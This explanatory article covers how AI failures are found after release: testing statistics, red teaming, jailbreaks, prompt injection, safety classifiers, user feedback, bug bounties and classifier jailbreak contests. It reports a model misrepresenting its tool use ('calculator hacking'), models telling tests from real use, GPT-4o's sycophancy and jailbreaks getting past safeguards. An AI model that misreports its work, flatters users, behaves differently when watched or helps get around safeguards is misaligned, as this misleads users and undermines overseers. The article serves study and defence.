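# How AI Model Failures Are Found After Release: User Reports, Bug Bounties, Jailbreak Communities and Outside Disclosure

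## Why some failures appear only after release

Companies that build AI models, such as OpenAI (ChatGPT) and Anthropic (Claude), test each new model before release. They run it on thousands of prompts, grade the answers, and ask people to try to provoke bad ones. Some failures still appear only after release. A failure can be a wrong or dishonest answer, help with something dangerous, or a refusal of a harmless request. Users, paid bug hunters, online communities and independent researchers find many of these, and the developer then has to work out whether a report is right and what to change.

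Some failures appear only after release because a popular model handles far more conversations in a day than any test suite contains, and because people type different kinds of prompts from the ones in tests.

### What tests before launch cover

A model's *pre-release coverage* is the kinds of input sampled in testing before launch. Coverage is always partial for a chatbot that takes questions about anything. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evaluation gap" between test results and real-world behavior, and concludes that testing cannot anticipate every way a model will fail. In one experiment it cites, language models tuned to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as promoting conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice. But their scores on standard benchmarks stayed close to those of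 more reliable models.

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI had access to real traffic when they studied why testing misses some failures. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* attributes the gap to test suites that are too narrow, prompts chosen because they were likely to cause trouble, and models that can tell a test from real use. When the team had GPT-5.2 label transcripts, it classed at least 98.9% of those from each kind of standard test as tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations, mostly because of obvious cues such as exam-style questions. If a model behaves differently when it picks up such cues, its test results don't show how it will behave in real use.

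One everyday failure that reached users is what OpenAI calls "calculator hacking". In some conversations, GPT-5.1 used its web browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. Each case probably does little harm, but it misleads the user about where the answer came from. OpenAI was not tracking this kind of misbehavior when it released GPT-5.1. In the later model GPT-5.4, it appeared in 35.2 of every 100,000 replies.

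Failures often cluster in a *failure region*, a set of similar inputs on which a model fails far more often than it does overall. For calculator hacking, a natural guess at the region is requests that involve a sum, in conversations where the browser tool is available, but Williams and colleagues give only the rate over all replies. A model can have a low failure rate overall and a high one inside a region, and a test suite with no prompts from that region won't reveal the high rate.

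### What a clean test result proves

Suppose a model fails on a share p of a large population of inputs, and a tester draws n prompts from it at random. The chance that the model passes all of them is (1 − p)^n. This chance is 5% when p is about 3/n, because ln(0.05) is almost exactly −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. A higher failure rate would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time, so after zero failures in n prompts, the tester can be 95% confident that the rate is at most about 3/n.

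Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, a reminder to surgeons, takes the rule from the statistician Hanley's 1983 paper "If nothing goes wrong is everything alright?"

By this rule, 300 prompts with no failures put an upper bound of 1% on the failure rate, and 10,000 put it at 0.03%. AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful requests, can lower the bound only to about 0.58%. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much such a result should change our beliefs about a model's failure rate. Suppose the rate is either 1% or 0.5%. Then 520 prompts with no failures shift the odds almost fourteenfold toward the lower rate. If the rate is instead either 0.1% or 0.05%, the same result has a probability of about 59% under the higher rate and 77% under the lower, so it barely helps distinguish them.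 Kaur concludes that current benchmarks are adequate for common kinds of harm but several orders of magnitude too small for rare ones.

The choice of test prompts is a bigger problem than their number. The 3/n bound holds only for inputs drawn in the same way as those prompts. Drug regulators know this problem well, since a side effect that never occurred in trials can still appear once a drug is on sale. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of drug-safety methods, notes that the rule of three also applies to subgroups, such as patients of one age or sex. Likewise, if a model passes a test of 10,000 prompts without a failure and 50 of those prompts are in Welsh, the bound is 0.03% for the whole test but 3/50, or 6%, for Welsh. If none of the prompts is in Welsh, the test gives no bound for Welsh.

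If a single test prompt has probability p0 of falling in a given failure region, all n prompts in a test miss that region with probability (1 − p0)^n. More testing helps as long as p0 is above zero. With p0 at one in 10,000, a test of 10,000 prompts misses the region 37% of the time, and a test of 50,000 misses it less than 1% of the time. When p0 is zero, the probability of missing the region is 1 for every n, so more testing of the same kind will never find it.

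Here is an example with assumed numbers:

- A chatbot handles 100 million conversations a day.
- One in a million of them, so 100 a day, falls in a failure region.
- Inside the region the model fails half the time.

That makes 50 failures a day that no test predicted. The overall failure rate is one in two million, which would look very good in a safety report. Even a tester who could sample real conversations perfectly would need about 6 million of them for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) also multiplies query volume by failure probability to calculate expected incidents from test results. The total depends too on what counts as a failure, for example whether it includes only harmful answers or every answer where the model should have refused.

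One remedy is to make test prompts resemble real use. Williams and colleagues take conversations that people had with an earlier model, remove identifying details, cut each one off after a user's message, and have the unreleased model write the next reply. An automated audit of such replies would have caught calculator hacking before GPT-5.1 came out. This method seems like an improvement over handwritten prompts, but it can still miss rare failures. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has roughly a 90% chance of not appearing in a simulation of 1 million.

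An audit may also miss a failure that is present in the data. Williams and colleagues checked about 700,000 samples from live GPT-5.4 traffic and assumed that their audit would reliably spot a new misbehavior only if it occurred at least ten times. Under that assumption, the smallest rate they could rule out was about 2.9 in 100,000, nearly seven times the figure from the rule of three.

The simulation also has to match the live product. For GPT-5.4, it predicted 1.7 cases of calculator hacking per 100,000 replies, about a twentieth of the real rate, apparently because the simulated environment differed from the real one. Old conversations also contain no examples of people using a new feature, so p0 may well be zero again for failures that depend on one.

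### Looking for failures on purpose

Random sampling finds rare failures slowly, so developers also look for them deliberately. In *red teaming*, people or programs try to make a model fail so that the developer can fix the failure. This raises p0 for the regions the red team thinks of.

A failed attack can be much stronger evidence of safety than a clean benchmark prompt. In Kaur's illustrative example, an attack campaign would succeed 90% of the time against an unsafe model and 10% against a safe one. One failed campaign is then as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 clean benchmark prompts for a harm that occurs once in a thousand. But a red team provides no evidence about the kinds of input that none of its members think to try. Bengio and colleagues caution that finding no risks does not mean the risks are low, and that the team's makeup, its instructions and the number of attack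 rounds can all change the result.

Much red teaming concerns *jailbreaks*, ways of prompting a model to do what its safeguards should block. Red teamers usually measure a jailbreak by its *attack success rate*, the share of attempts that get the blocked answer. A narrow jailbreak unblocks one specific behavior, while a *universal jailbreak* is a single technique that unblocks a whole class of harmful requests. Developers worry most about universal jailbreaks because serious harm usually takes several steps, and a broad technique is more likely to cover all of them.

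A model can respond safely to openly harmful requests but do badly against jailbreaks. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) therefore tests systems under both conditions, using the same hazards and grading, and treats the drop in safety under attack as a separate measure.

An AI agent is a model that carries out tasks with tools. In a *prompt injection* attack, someone other than the user plants text in material the agent reads, such as a web page or an email, and the text makes the agent act against the user's wishes. *Against The Achilles' Heel* (2024), a survey of red teaming, describes this as hijacking the model's intended task.

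Many developers add a *safety classifier*, a smaller model that checks the main model's requests or answers and blocks those it judges harmful. A harmless request that a safeguard blocks is a *false positive*. Making a classifier stricter lets fewer harmful requests through but produces more false positives. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the company's original classifiers cut the attack success rate from 86% to 4.4% but refused an extra 0.38% of harmless queries. A newer version refused 0.05% of harmless queries during a month of real traffic. At that rate, a service that received 100 million harmless queries a day would still refuse 50,000 of them.

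Red teamers spent over 1,700 hours on the newer system and made 198,000 attempts. They found one high-risk vulnerability and no universal jailbreak. These results don't reliably bound the chance of a universal jailbreak. The rule of three would give an upper bound of about 1.5 per 100,000 attempts, but it assumes that attempts are independent, and attackers learn from one attempt to the next. The sample also contains only the methods that these particular people tried, so any bound would be very limited in scope.

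Classifiers can also fail on particular types of input. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) finds that average scores for prompt injection detectors do not show that the detectors do badly on whole types of prompt. Short prompts with little context were harder for every family of detector in the study. Harmless prompts containing attack-like vocabulary were also difficult. When set to allow very few false positives, some detectors caught almost none of the real attacks in the test condition built around these harmless prompts.

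Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in 2026, shows how a safeguard can fail in use. Anthropic gave it classifiers for dangerous cybersecurity requests, with a wider "safety margin" than on earlier models. This means the classifiers also block some requests that are probably harmless, so that fewer harmful ones get through. After launch, Amazon reported a technique that got past them. According to Anthropic, the technique opened up one borderline behavior, which involved only routine defensive work, and the company trained an improved classifier to block it. Even a narrow failure can have large consequences. In June 2026 the US government ordered a suspension of access to Fable 5 because of a jailbreak that Anthropic described as "a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak", as quoted by Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI.

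### From a failure to a repair

Findings from outside the company reach a developer through four main channels:

- **User reports:** people who run into a bad answer in ordinary use flag it in the product, write to the company or complain in public.
- **Bug bounties:** a developer makes a standing offer of payment for reports of faults that meet published rules.
- **Jailbreak communities:** people share and compare jailbreak prompts on public forums, where the developer can read them too.
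- **Outside disclosure:** independent researchers test a model and tell the developer what they found, often agreeing to hold back publication until there is a fix or a set time has passed.

Whatever the channel, a finding has to go through the same five steps. Someone encounters the failure, notices it and reports it. The developer then confirms it and fixes it.

With heavy use, people will encounter the failure, up to 50 a day in the assumed example. Noticing it is harder. A user who asks for a sum and gets the correct total has little reason to check whether the model ran the search that supposedly produced it. Many people who do notice never report the failure, for reasons that vary from group to group. These losses compound, so 50 failures a day may produce a report within hours or only after months.

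A model's answers vary from run to run, so the developer may have to try the same prompt many times to confirm a failure. The effort is worthwhile because, as Kaur points out, a reproduced failure is strong evidence that the model is capable of the behavior, whereas a model capable of a rare behavior is almost as likely to pass a test for it as a model that is incapable of it.

Developers can repair a failure with further training, a new classifier or a change to the product around the model. A repair can also make a safeguard too strict, which is itself a failure. Anthropic had to adjust Fable 5's biology classifier after launch so that it would block many fewer harmless requests. Biologists asking ordinary questions are among the first to notice this kind of problem.

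## Reports and feedback from ordinary users

Ordinary users can report a bad answer through a rating button, a report form, a support ticket or a public post. These routes give the developer different amounts of evidence, and users report only a small share of failures.

### What the developer receives

Chatbots usually have a thumbs-up and a thumbs-down button under each answer. According to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, when someone with a consumer account rates an answer, the company stores the whole related conversation for up to five years. Anthropic may use the conversation for research or training after removing the link to the user's ID, and does not combine it with the person's other chats. OpenAI also ties feedback to the entire conversation, even for people who have opted out of training, according to *How your data is used to improve model performance*. In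 the Playground, OpenAI's page where developers try out models, users can attach the conversation so far and any uploaded files to a thumbs-down if their organization has enabled this.

If a report includes the conversation, an engineer can read the prompt and run it again. But a thumbs-down with no comment on a long answer could be about one false sentence, the tone or a refusal, and it is hard to ask the user once their ID has been removed. Report forms partly solve this by asking for a category or a comment. Google directs complaints about its models' content to in-product feedback, not its bug bounty.

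Support staff can ask questions about a ticket, but they may see only what the user pasted in. A public post reaches journalists and other users, who can try the prompt themselves, but it is often a screenshot without the earlier messages, and the developer has to find it.

Large developers probably don't read most user ratings individually. OpenAI uses them in bulk to compare model versions and as a training signal, and both uses contributed to a well-known failure in April 2025.

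### How often people give feedback

Users rarely rate AI answers explicitly. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025) studied the logs of 372 developers who used a coding assistant inside Google. Over nine weeks, the developers sent about 36,000 messages and rated about 200 answers, or 0.6%. Users of Meta's chatbot can press and hold a message to give it a heart, or "love" reaction, but they do this for about 0.1% of the chatbot's messages, according to Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*.

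The rate was much higher for the research chatbot in *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (2023). Users gave a thumbs-up to 2.6% of its messages and a thumbs-down to 2.2%, and 31% of users gave at least one rating. People who try a research system probably expect to give feedback, so the lower figures seem a better guide to everyday products. Only about one in 20 thumbs-downs was for an inappropriate answer. Most were for nonsensical or off-topic answers, which users can easily recognize.

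Many users who never press a button complain to the model instead. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, looked for four kinds of negative feedback in chat logs:

- The user rephrases the request.
- The user points out that the answer is wrong.
- The user points out the error and gives a correction.
- The user asks for something the answer left out.

Researchers labeled users' follow-up messages in 109 conversations from two public collections, WildChat and LMSYS. WildChat gave users free access to GPT models in exchange for sharing their logs, while people mostly used LMSYS to compare models. More than half of the follow-up messages contained feedback, and very little of it was positive.

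Other counts are much lower, even for the same collection. *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* (2024) found feedback in 485 of the first 1,000 WildChat conversations with more than one exchange. *WildFeedback* (2024), which used a rubric derived from conversations with thumbs ratings, found it in 12.8% of 148,715 conversations. Much of the gap probably comes from differing definitions, since a request for more detail can count as a complaint or as the next step in the task. Automatic detection is also weak. The best prompt Liu and colleagues tried found only 36% of the messages that people had labeled as feedback, and 39% of the messages it flagged were not feedback.

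Nam and colleagues used a simpler method, having a language model rate the tone of each follow-up message. About 7% of all messages were negative and 1% positive, so tone provided feedback on more than 13 times as many messages as the rating buttons did. The model's labels matched human judgment for 75% of a sample, and for 85% of the messages it had marked negative. Conversations with negative messages lasted about ten turns, compared with four for neutral ones, so a developer could look for problems in unusually long conversations even when nobody complains.

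Researchers disagree about how useful these complaints are. Liu and colleagues used them to generate better training answers, which improved performance on short test questions but not on longer, more complex ones. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) had models revise faulty answers with and without the user's feedback. On real conversations, the larger of two models fixed the problem in 70% of cases without feedback and 89% with it, while the smaller model fixed it in 26% and 53%.

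The same experiment suggests one reason others found feedback unhelpful. When the larger model needed the feedback to fix a problem, an AI judge comparing the two revisions preferred the corrected one just 34% of the time. A developer who relies on AI graders to sort complaints could therefore dismiss valid ones. The exact figures for real conversations are uncertain because the automated check for whether a problem was fixed agreed only weakly with human labels on those conversations. The check agreed well with human labels on a second set of answers, in which the researchers had planted the errors themselves, and feedback helped there too.

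Much feedback also reflects personal preference rather than a fault in the model, as when someone asks for a pasta recipe and then adds that it should be vegan. Don-Yehiya and colleagues had a model pick out the complaints that should apply to everyone who asks the same question, and it selected only 47.9% of them.

### The odds that a failure gets reported

The chance that a failure reaches someone who can fix it is a product of three probabilities:

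P(reported) = P(noticed) × P(sent, if noticed) × P(reaches someone who can act, if sent)

Suppose users notice one failure in ten, report one in a hundred of those they notice, and every report reaches someone who can act on it. Then one failure in 1,000 leads to a report (0.1 × 0.01 × 1 = 0.001). In the earlier example of a chatbot with 50 unpredicted failures a day, that means one report every 20 days on average. The chance of at least one report is 30% in the first week and reaches 95% after about 60 days. If only one report in ten reaches someone who can act on it, the average wait grows to 200 days.

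These values are assumptions, though the Google logs give a rough check on the second. The developers sent about 2,500 messages with a negative tone and rated about 200 answers. Even if every rating was a thumbs-down on an answer that drew a negative message, they rated at most about 8% of the answers they were visibly unhappy with, and the true share is probably well below that.

The chance that a user will notice a failure varies most from one kind of failure to another. Users notice every time a harmless question is refused, but hardly anyone notices calculator hacking when the total is right. If the two happened equally often, the developer would receive far more reports about refusals and could easily conclude that they were the bigger problem. Nam and colleagues point out that a user can be satisfied with an answer that is plausible but subtly wrong.

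One report may not be enough either. A developer with thousands of thumbs-downs might act only after seeing, say, five similar ones. If users report one in every 1,000 failures, five reports would take 5,000 failures on average, or 100 days in the example.

### How user ratings helped cause a failure in GPT-4o

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the most widely used model in ChatGPT, and it began to flatter people and agree with them far too readily, which researchers call *sycophancy*. OpenAI acknowledged in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the model also validated doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. In the thread *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)* on the company's forum, a user complained that it called people "brilliant, visionary, sometimes even divine".

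OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The April update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs ratings, along with changes to memory and other features. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users sometimes favor answers that agree with them, so the ratings probably made the problem worse. OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. Both accounts came out within days of the rollback, and neither separates the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes.

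Before launch, OpenAI ran the model on fixed sets of test prompts, and the results generally looked good. It also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their responses with those of other users. The users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behavior felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for a while. The company weighed the testers' impressions against the positive test results and chose to launch.

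The A/B test was badly suited to catching this fault because it measured thumbs ratings, among other things. A model that had learned to get thumbs-ups would do well on such a test even if its answers had not improved.

The rollout began on Thursday, April 24 and finished the next day. OpenAI watched early usage, internal signals and user feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear something was wrong. Late that night, about three days after the rollout began, the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives with every conversation, to reduce the flattery. On Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours and was complete about five days after the rollout began.

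That is much faster than the 20-day wait in the example, probably because the fault was so common. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users. If each of them had met the flattery once a week and one in 1,000 had reported it, they would have sent about 70,000 reports a day.

OpenAI then changed how it approves releases. It committed to blocking a launch over problems with hallucination, deception, reliability or personality, even when the evidence is testers' impressions and the A/B test results look good. It began adding sycophancy tests to the release process, and planned to give hands-on testing more weight and to let volunteers try some updates first in an "alpha" phase. OpenAI had not announced the April update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle. It promised to announce even small updates in future and to explain their known limitations.

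Han and colleagues at Meta trained versions of the Llama model with an extra reward for answers likely to get a love reaction. In a live test, the version with the most weight on this reward received 28% more love reactions than the baseline, but its tone became more "bubbly" and its scores for helpfulness and safety fell. When the training went too far, the models kept ending conversations with lines like "Bye! Sending Love!" The reward also penalized some appropriate refusals, since people rarely react warmly to a refusal. *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue* (2023) found that choosing answers by whether the user was likely to reply produced more controversial messages, perhaps because provocative messages get more replies.

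Ratings can also miss harm that users don't recognize. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined over 500,000 Claude interactions that users had rated. Interactions with a moderate or severe potential to distort the user's beliefs, values or actions had a higher share of thumbs-ups than average. So did those in which the user had apparently come to believe something false. Ratings were below average when users had acted on the model's guidance against their own values, and these users had often expressed regret. Training doesn't automatically reinforce such distortion, however. In a separate test with 360 artificial prompts, a standard *preference model*, which scores answers during training, neither strongly encouraged nor strongly discouraged it.

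Some users learn to spot sycophancy. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) analyzed 3,600 Reddit posts from the second half of 2025, along with their comments. People pitched deliberately weak business ideas to see if ChatGPT would object, gave the same prompt to other chatbots, or reframed a question to see if the answer reversed. These tests take much more work than pressing a feedback button. Other users, including people dealing with trauma or isolation, wanted the affirmation, and they have little reason to report it as a fault.

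### Users as auditors

Users sometimes go beyond reporting a bad output and investigate the system together. In *Everyday Algorithm Auditing*, Shen, DeVos and colleagues (2021) use the title phrase for cases where people detect and probe an algorithm's harmful behavior through ordinary use. They collected 15 cases and studied four closely, including two about how Twitter cropped photos.

Twitter used a neural network to predict which part of a photo people were most likely to look at, and cropped previews to that part. In September 2020 a researcher named Madland posted a picture from a Zoom call with a Black colleague, to show that Zoom's software had failed to recognize the colleague's face. Twitter's preview showed only Madland, even after he swapped the two sides of the image.

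Other users ran their own tests. One put the politicians Mitch McConnell and Barack Obama at opposite ends of a long image, and the preview showed McConnell whichever end he was at. Someone suggested McConnell's red tie might be the cause, so a tester swapped the ties and got the same result. People also varied the background, the contrast and the number of faces, and tried cartoon characters and dogs.

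Twitter replied that it had tested the system for bias before using it. After the posts drew wide press coverage, it promised to rely less on machine learning for cropping, give users more control and make previews accurate. According to *WeAudit* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2025), Twitter launched an "algorithmic bias bounty" in 2021, which invited people to look for harmful biases in the cropping algorithm. Users chose their own test images and were probably more likely to share striking results, so their posts gave good reason to investigate but could not establish how often the bias occurred.

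Users have found problems that specialists missed in other systems too. Shen and colleagues describe a team that spent many months reducing gender and racial bias in an image captioning system. The team learned only after release that the system labeled mosques and synagogues as "churches". In another case, an engineer noticed that Google Translate turned the Persian for "condolences" into "congratulations" when the phrase was addressed to people of certain countries, such as Lebanon. Deng and colleagues cite a study in which people with disabilities reviewed AI-generated images and pointed out that the images mostly showed disabled people in wheelchairs, looking sad and lonely.

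The specialists had not thought to test these inputs, so in the notation used earlier, p0 was probably zero or close to it. DeVos and colleagues (2022) used diaries, workshops and think-aloud sessions to study how users come up with such tests. The users' strategies depended heavily on their experiences of and exposure to social biases, according to *Participation and Division of Labor in User-Driven Algorithm Audits* (2023).

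Many user audits achieve little, and weak evidence isn't always the reason. In January 2019, well before the Madland case, a user noticed a Twitter preview that cut off the heads of two women but not those of the two men beside them. Few people joined in, hardly anyone ran further tests, and the complaint had little effect. Booking.com users showed that a guest who chose the worst option for everything still gave a hotel 2.5 out of 10. They had no way to talk to each other on the site, and the finding got little publicity, though the company later lowered the minimum score to 1. By contrast, some business owners suspected Yelp of hiding good reviews of firms that didn't buy advertising. They had a busy forum, attracted a lot of publicity and filed lawsuits, but never proved the bias.

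A developer can do little with a report that only expresses a suspicion or shows one bad output. A more useful report includes the exact prompt, a comparison that isolates the cause, and an explanation of who the output harms. WeAudit is a tool designed to collect this information from ordinary users. It shows the results of different prompts side by side, gives examples of other people's findings, and has a structured report form. Other users can then discuss and verify each report. In early sessions with 11 users, Deng and colleagues noticed that people found more problems when they drew on their own lives, for example by testing prompts about places they had lived, but most did this only after someone told them to.

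In the main study, 45 people used WeAudit for three weeks to test Stable Diffusion, an open-source image generator. Ten people who work on generative AI in industry then looked at the reports, found them actionable and could imagine using the tool in their own work. Their opinions are weaker evidence than a company fixing a reported fault would be.

A later system, described in *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (Park, Barreto and colleagues, 2026), automates more of the process. AI agents suggest prompts to the human auditor, point out possible failures and draft the report. Another agent combines findings from many sessions into a dashboard, where the developer's staff can pick out those that need attention.

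## Bug bounties for model behavior

A thumbs-down rating rarely gives a developer enough evidence to find a fault. Bug bounties pay people to look for faults and write down how to reproduce them. Software companies have long used bounties to find security holes, and since 2023 AI developers have extended them to some kinds of model misbehavior.

### How a bounty works

Many companies run their bounties through a platform such as HackerOne or Bugcrowd. *From Reviewers' Lens* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) divides the process into four stages: researchers submit reports, reviewers check them, the company fixes confirmed faults, and it pays rewards according to its rules. Each program has a *scope*, a list of the systems and kinds of fault it pays for. Reviewers reject reports outside the scope, even if the fault is real.

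Bounties for jailbreaks usually add an application and a promise of secrecy. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* works like this:

1. A researcher applies, and Anthropic invites the people it accepts to join on HackerOne. They sign a nondisclosure agreement.
2. Anthropic gives them a list of harmful questions about biology and free access to a test version of its most advanced public model, with the same classifiers.
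3. They look for a universal jailbreak that gets detailed answers across the questions. They can report one at any time.
4. Anthropic grades the answers for detail and accuracy, and pays up to $35,000 for each new universal jailbreak.
5. Participants may tell people that they took part. They may not publish a jailbreak without Anthropic's consent, even after the company has fixed it.

A bounty can also test a safeguard before release. In May 2025, Anthropic (2025) offered up to $25,000 for universal jailbreaks of classifiers it had not yet deployed. It kept that round invite-only so it could give participants timely feedback.

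### What the programs pay for

OpenAI opened its Safety Bug Bounty to the public in March 2026, mainly for faults in AI agents (OpenAI, 2026). The top reward is $7,500, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*. The program follows the rules of OpenAI's older security bounty, with some additions. Those rules require researchers to keep a fault confidential until OpenAI authorizes disclosure, which the company aims to do within 90 days.

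OpenAI pays for universal jailbreaks through a separate Bio Bounty. In April, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered $25,000 to the first person to get answers to all five of its biosafety questions with a single prompt. In July, OpenAI (2026) doubled the reward and turned the bounty into an ongoing program.

Google launched its AI Vulnerability Reward Program in October 2025. The highest base reward is $20,000, for attacks that change a victim's account or data in flagship products such as Search and Gemini, as SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reports. Multipliers can raise a payment to $30,000, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward*.

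| Program | What counts | Who may enter | Top reward | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Safety Bug Bounty (March 2026) | Prompt injections that hijack another person's agent, other harmful actions by agents, leaks of OpenAI's proprietary information, ways around account restrictions | The public | $7,500 | After OpenAI authorizes it |
| OpenAI Bio Bounty (April and July 2026) | A universal jailbreak that gets answers to OpenAI's biosafety questions | Vetted experts and approved applicants | $25,000 in April, $50,000 from July | Nondisclosure agreement |
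| Anthropic Model Safety Bug Bounty (terms of May 2026) | A new universal jailbreak that gets detailed answers to harmful biology questions | Approved applicants | $35,000 | Only with Anthropic's consent, even after a fix |
| Google AI Vulnerability Reward Program (October 2025) | Attacks that change a victim's account or data, leak sensitive information or steal a model's parameters, among others | The public | $20,000, or $30,000 with multipliers | After reasonable notice to Google |

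Reports of security holes can earn much more. OpenAI's main bug bounty now pays up to $172,000 for exceptional critical findings, according to *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026).

The two public programs pay mostly for faults that let one person harm another. Google's (2023) original criteria for AI products included hidden prompt injections that change a victim's account, but excluded jailbreaks and false answers in the researcher's own session. The 2025 program excludes prompt injections, apparently meaning those that users type themselves, since it still covers attacks that change a victim's data.

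Companies disagree about which prompt injections qualify for a bug bounty. The code-hosting site GitHub generally rejects reports of prompt injection through content that a user chose to give an AI tool, reasoning that the user decided to trust that content. OpenAI's announcement makes no such exception, and its program covers text that reliably hijacks a user's browser agent.

Everyday failures rarely qualify for a reward. OpenAI's safety program requires a fault that an attacker could abuse to cause material harm and that has a clear fix. ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse* quotes the company as saying it "cannot reward requests for general product improvements". Calculator hacking and GPT-4o's sycophancy both arose without an attacker, so a user who had carefully documented either would probably have earned nothing. A biologist who reported repeated refusals of harmless questions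 would probably earn nothing either.

### Why most jailbreaks earn nothing

OpenAI's first bug bounty, launched in April 2023, offered $200 to $20,000 for security faults (OpenAI, 2023). The program's terms excluded jailbreaks because model safety issues "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed" and often need substantial research. OpenAI asked people to report such issues through a separate form, without a reward.

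Brown and Jaycox (2024), in *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet*, gave Google's reasons:

- A jailbreak typically affects only the session of the person using it, which makes its impact hard to assess.
- Google pays the first person to report a fault, and it is hard to tell whether two jailbreaks are really the same one.
- A model may have an infinite number of jailbreaks, and it may be infeasible to fix them all.

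When Google launched the 2025 program, it also gave a practical reason for directing complaints about content to in-product feedback. *How we're securing the AI frontier* (Kotsovinos and Flynn, 2025) explains that this feedback records details safety teams need to diagnose the behavior, such as the user's context and the model version. These details matter. Brown and Jaycox say that even a well-written report with a clear screen recording was sometimes not enough to reproduce a fault, partly because closely related models can respond differently. But Google could ask for the same details on a bounty form, and in-product feedback doesn't pay anyone for weeks of work.

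The argument that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session is weaker, because a jailbreak that produces usable instructions for a weapon could harm other people. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs* (2026), an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that developers should at least pay for jailbreaks that give substantial help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Researchers had also consistently asked Google to do more about jailbreaks. Google acknowledged that jailbreaks have negative effects and planned grants for selected researchers to study them.

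The biology bounties avoid some of Google's objections. Reviewers can judge impact by whether a jailbreak gets detailed answers to every question on a fixed list. Requiring a universal jailbreak also keeps the number of valid reports small. Reviewers still have to judge whether a jailbreak is new, and Anthropic's terms give the company sole discretion over what qualifies.

I think the exclusion makes sense for trivial jailbreaks, such as getting a model to be rude or to repeat something a search engine would find. It is harder to defend for narrow jailbreaks that unlock one dangerous capability. Anthropic described the jailbreak that led to the suspension of Claude Fable 5 as narrow, so it would not have met the definition in the company's biology bounty. However, Anthropic has a separate HackerOne program for cyber jailbreaks.

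### Two trials of Anthropic's classifiers

Anthropic has paid people over several rounds to attack its Constitutional Classifiers, the safety classifiers described earlier. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports the results of two early rounds.

In the earlier trial, Anthropic invited independent jailbreakers to attack a prototype safeguard on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It gave them ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harms, and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak that got detailed answers to all ten. Over two months, 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying, but none found a universal jailbreak.

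However, the prototype was impractical for normal use because it refused too many harmless questions and took a lot of computing power to run. A classifier that blocked every request would also have passed this trial, so the result is weak evidence of how a usable version would perform. Anthropic then built a version that had far fewer false positives and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

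The updated version appears to be the one Anthropic opened to the public from February 3 to 10, 2025. This time participants faced eight questions, all about chemical weapons. The company counted 339 participants, apparently only people who got past the first question. They had more than 300,000 chats with the system and spent about 3,700 hours on it.

The system held for five days. On the sixth and seventh days, four participants got detailed answers to all eight questions. Anthropic judged that one had a universal jailbreak and that another's was borderline, because that participant had to give the model parts of an answer and make significant changes for some questions. The other two jailbreaks did not meet its criteria. Anthropic had announced prizes of $10,000 and $20,000 on the third day, and it paid the four participants a total of $55,000.

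The updated classifiers may have been weaker than the prototype, but the numbers don't show it. If a universal jailbreak of the prototype took as much effort to find as the one in the demo, or 3,700 hours on average, the chance of finding none in 3,000 hours would be e^(−3,000/3,700), or about 44%. Counting the borderline case as well doubles the rate and lowers the chance to about 20%. Both figures assume that people find jailbreaks at a steady rate, which is only roughly true.

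The demo was also easier to attack than a real product in two ways that Anthropic describes. An automated grader told participants right away whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas someone trying to make a weapon would have to follow the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week. In a live product, it could have investigated users who kept triggering them and then updated the classifiers.

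The grader made mistakes too. It had Claude compare each answer with one from a model without safeguards, but it refused to grade about 1% of submissions, including 10% of those for the fourth question. Anthropic estimates that 0.26% of all submissions would have been graded differently on a rerun. Only four people completed the contest, so even a few grading errors could have changed the result, and Anthropic therefore regraded the submissions of two people who had passed the seventh question but not the last.

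### Single failures and systematic flaws

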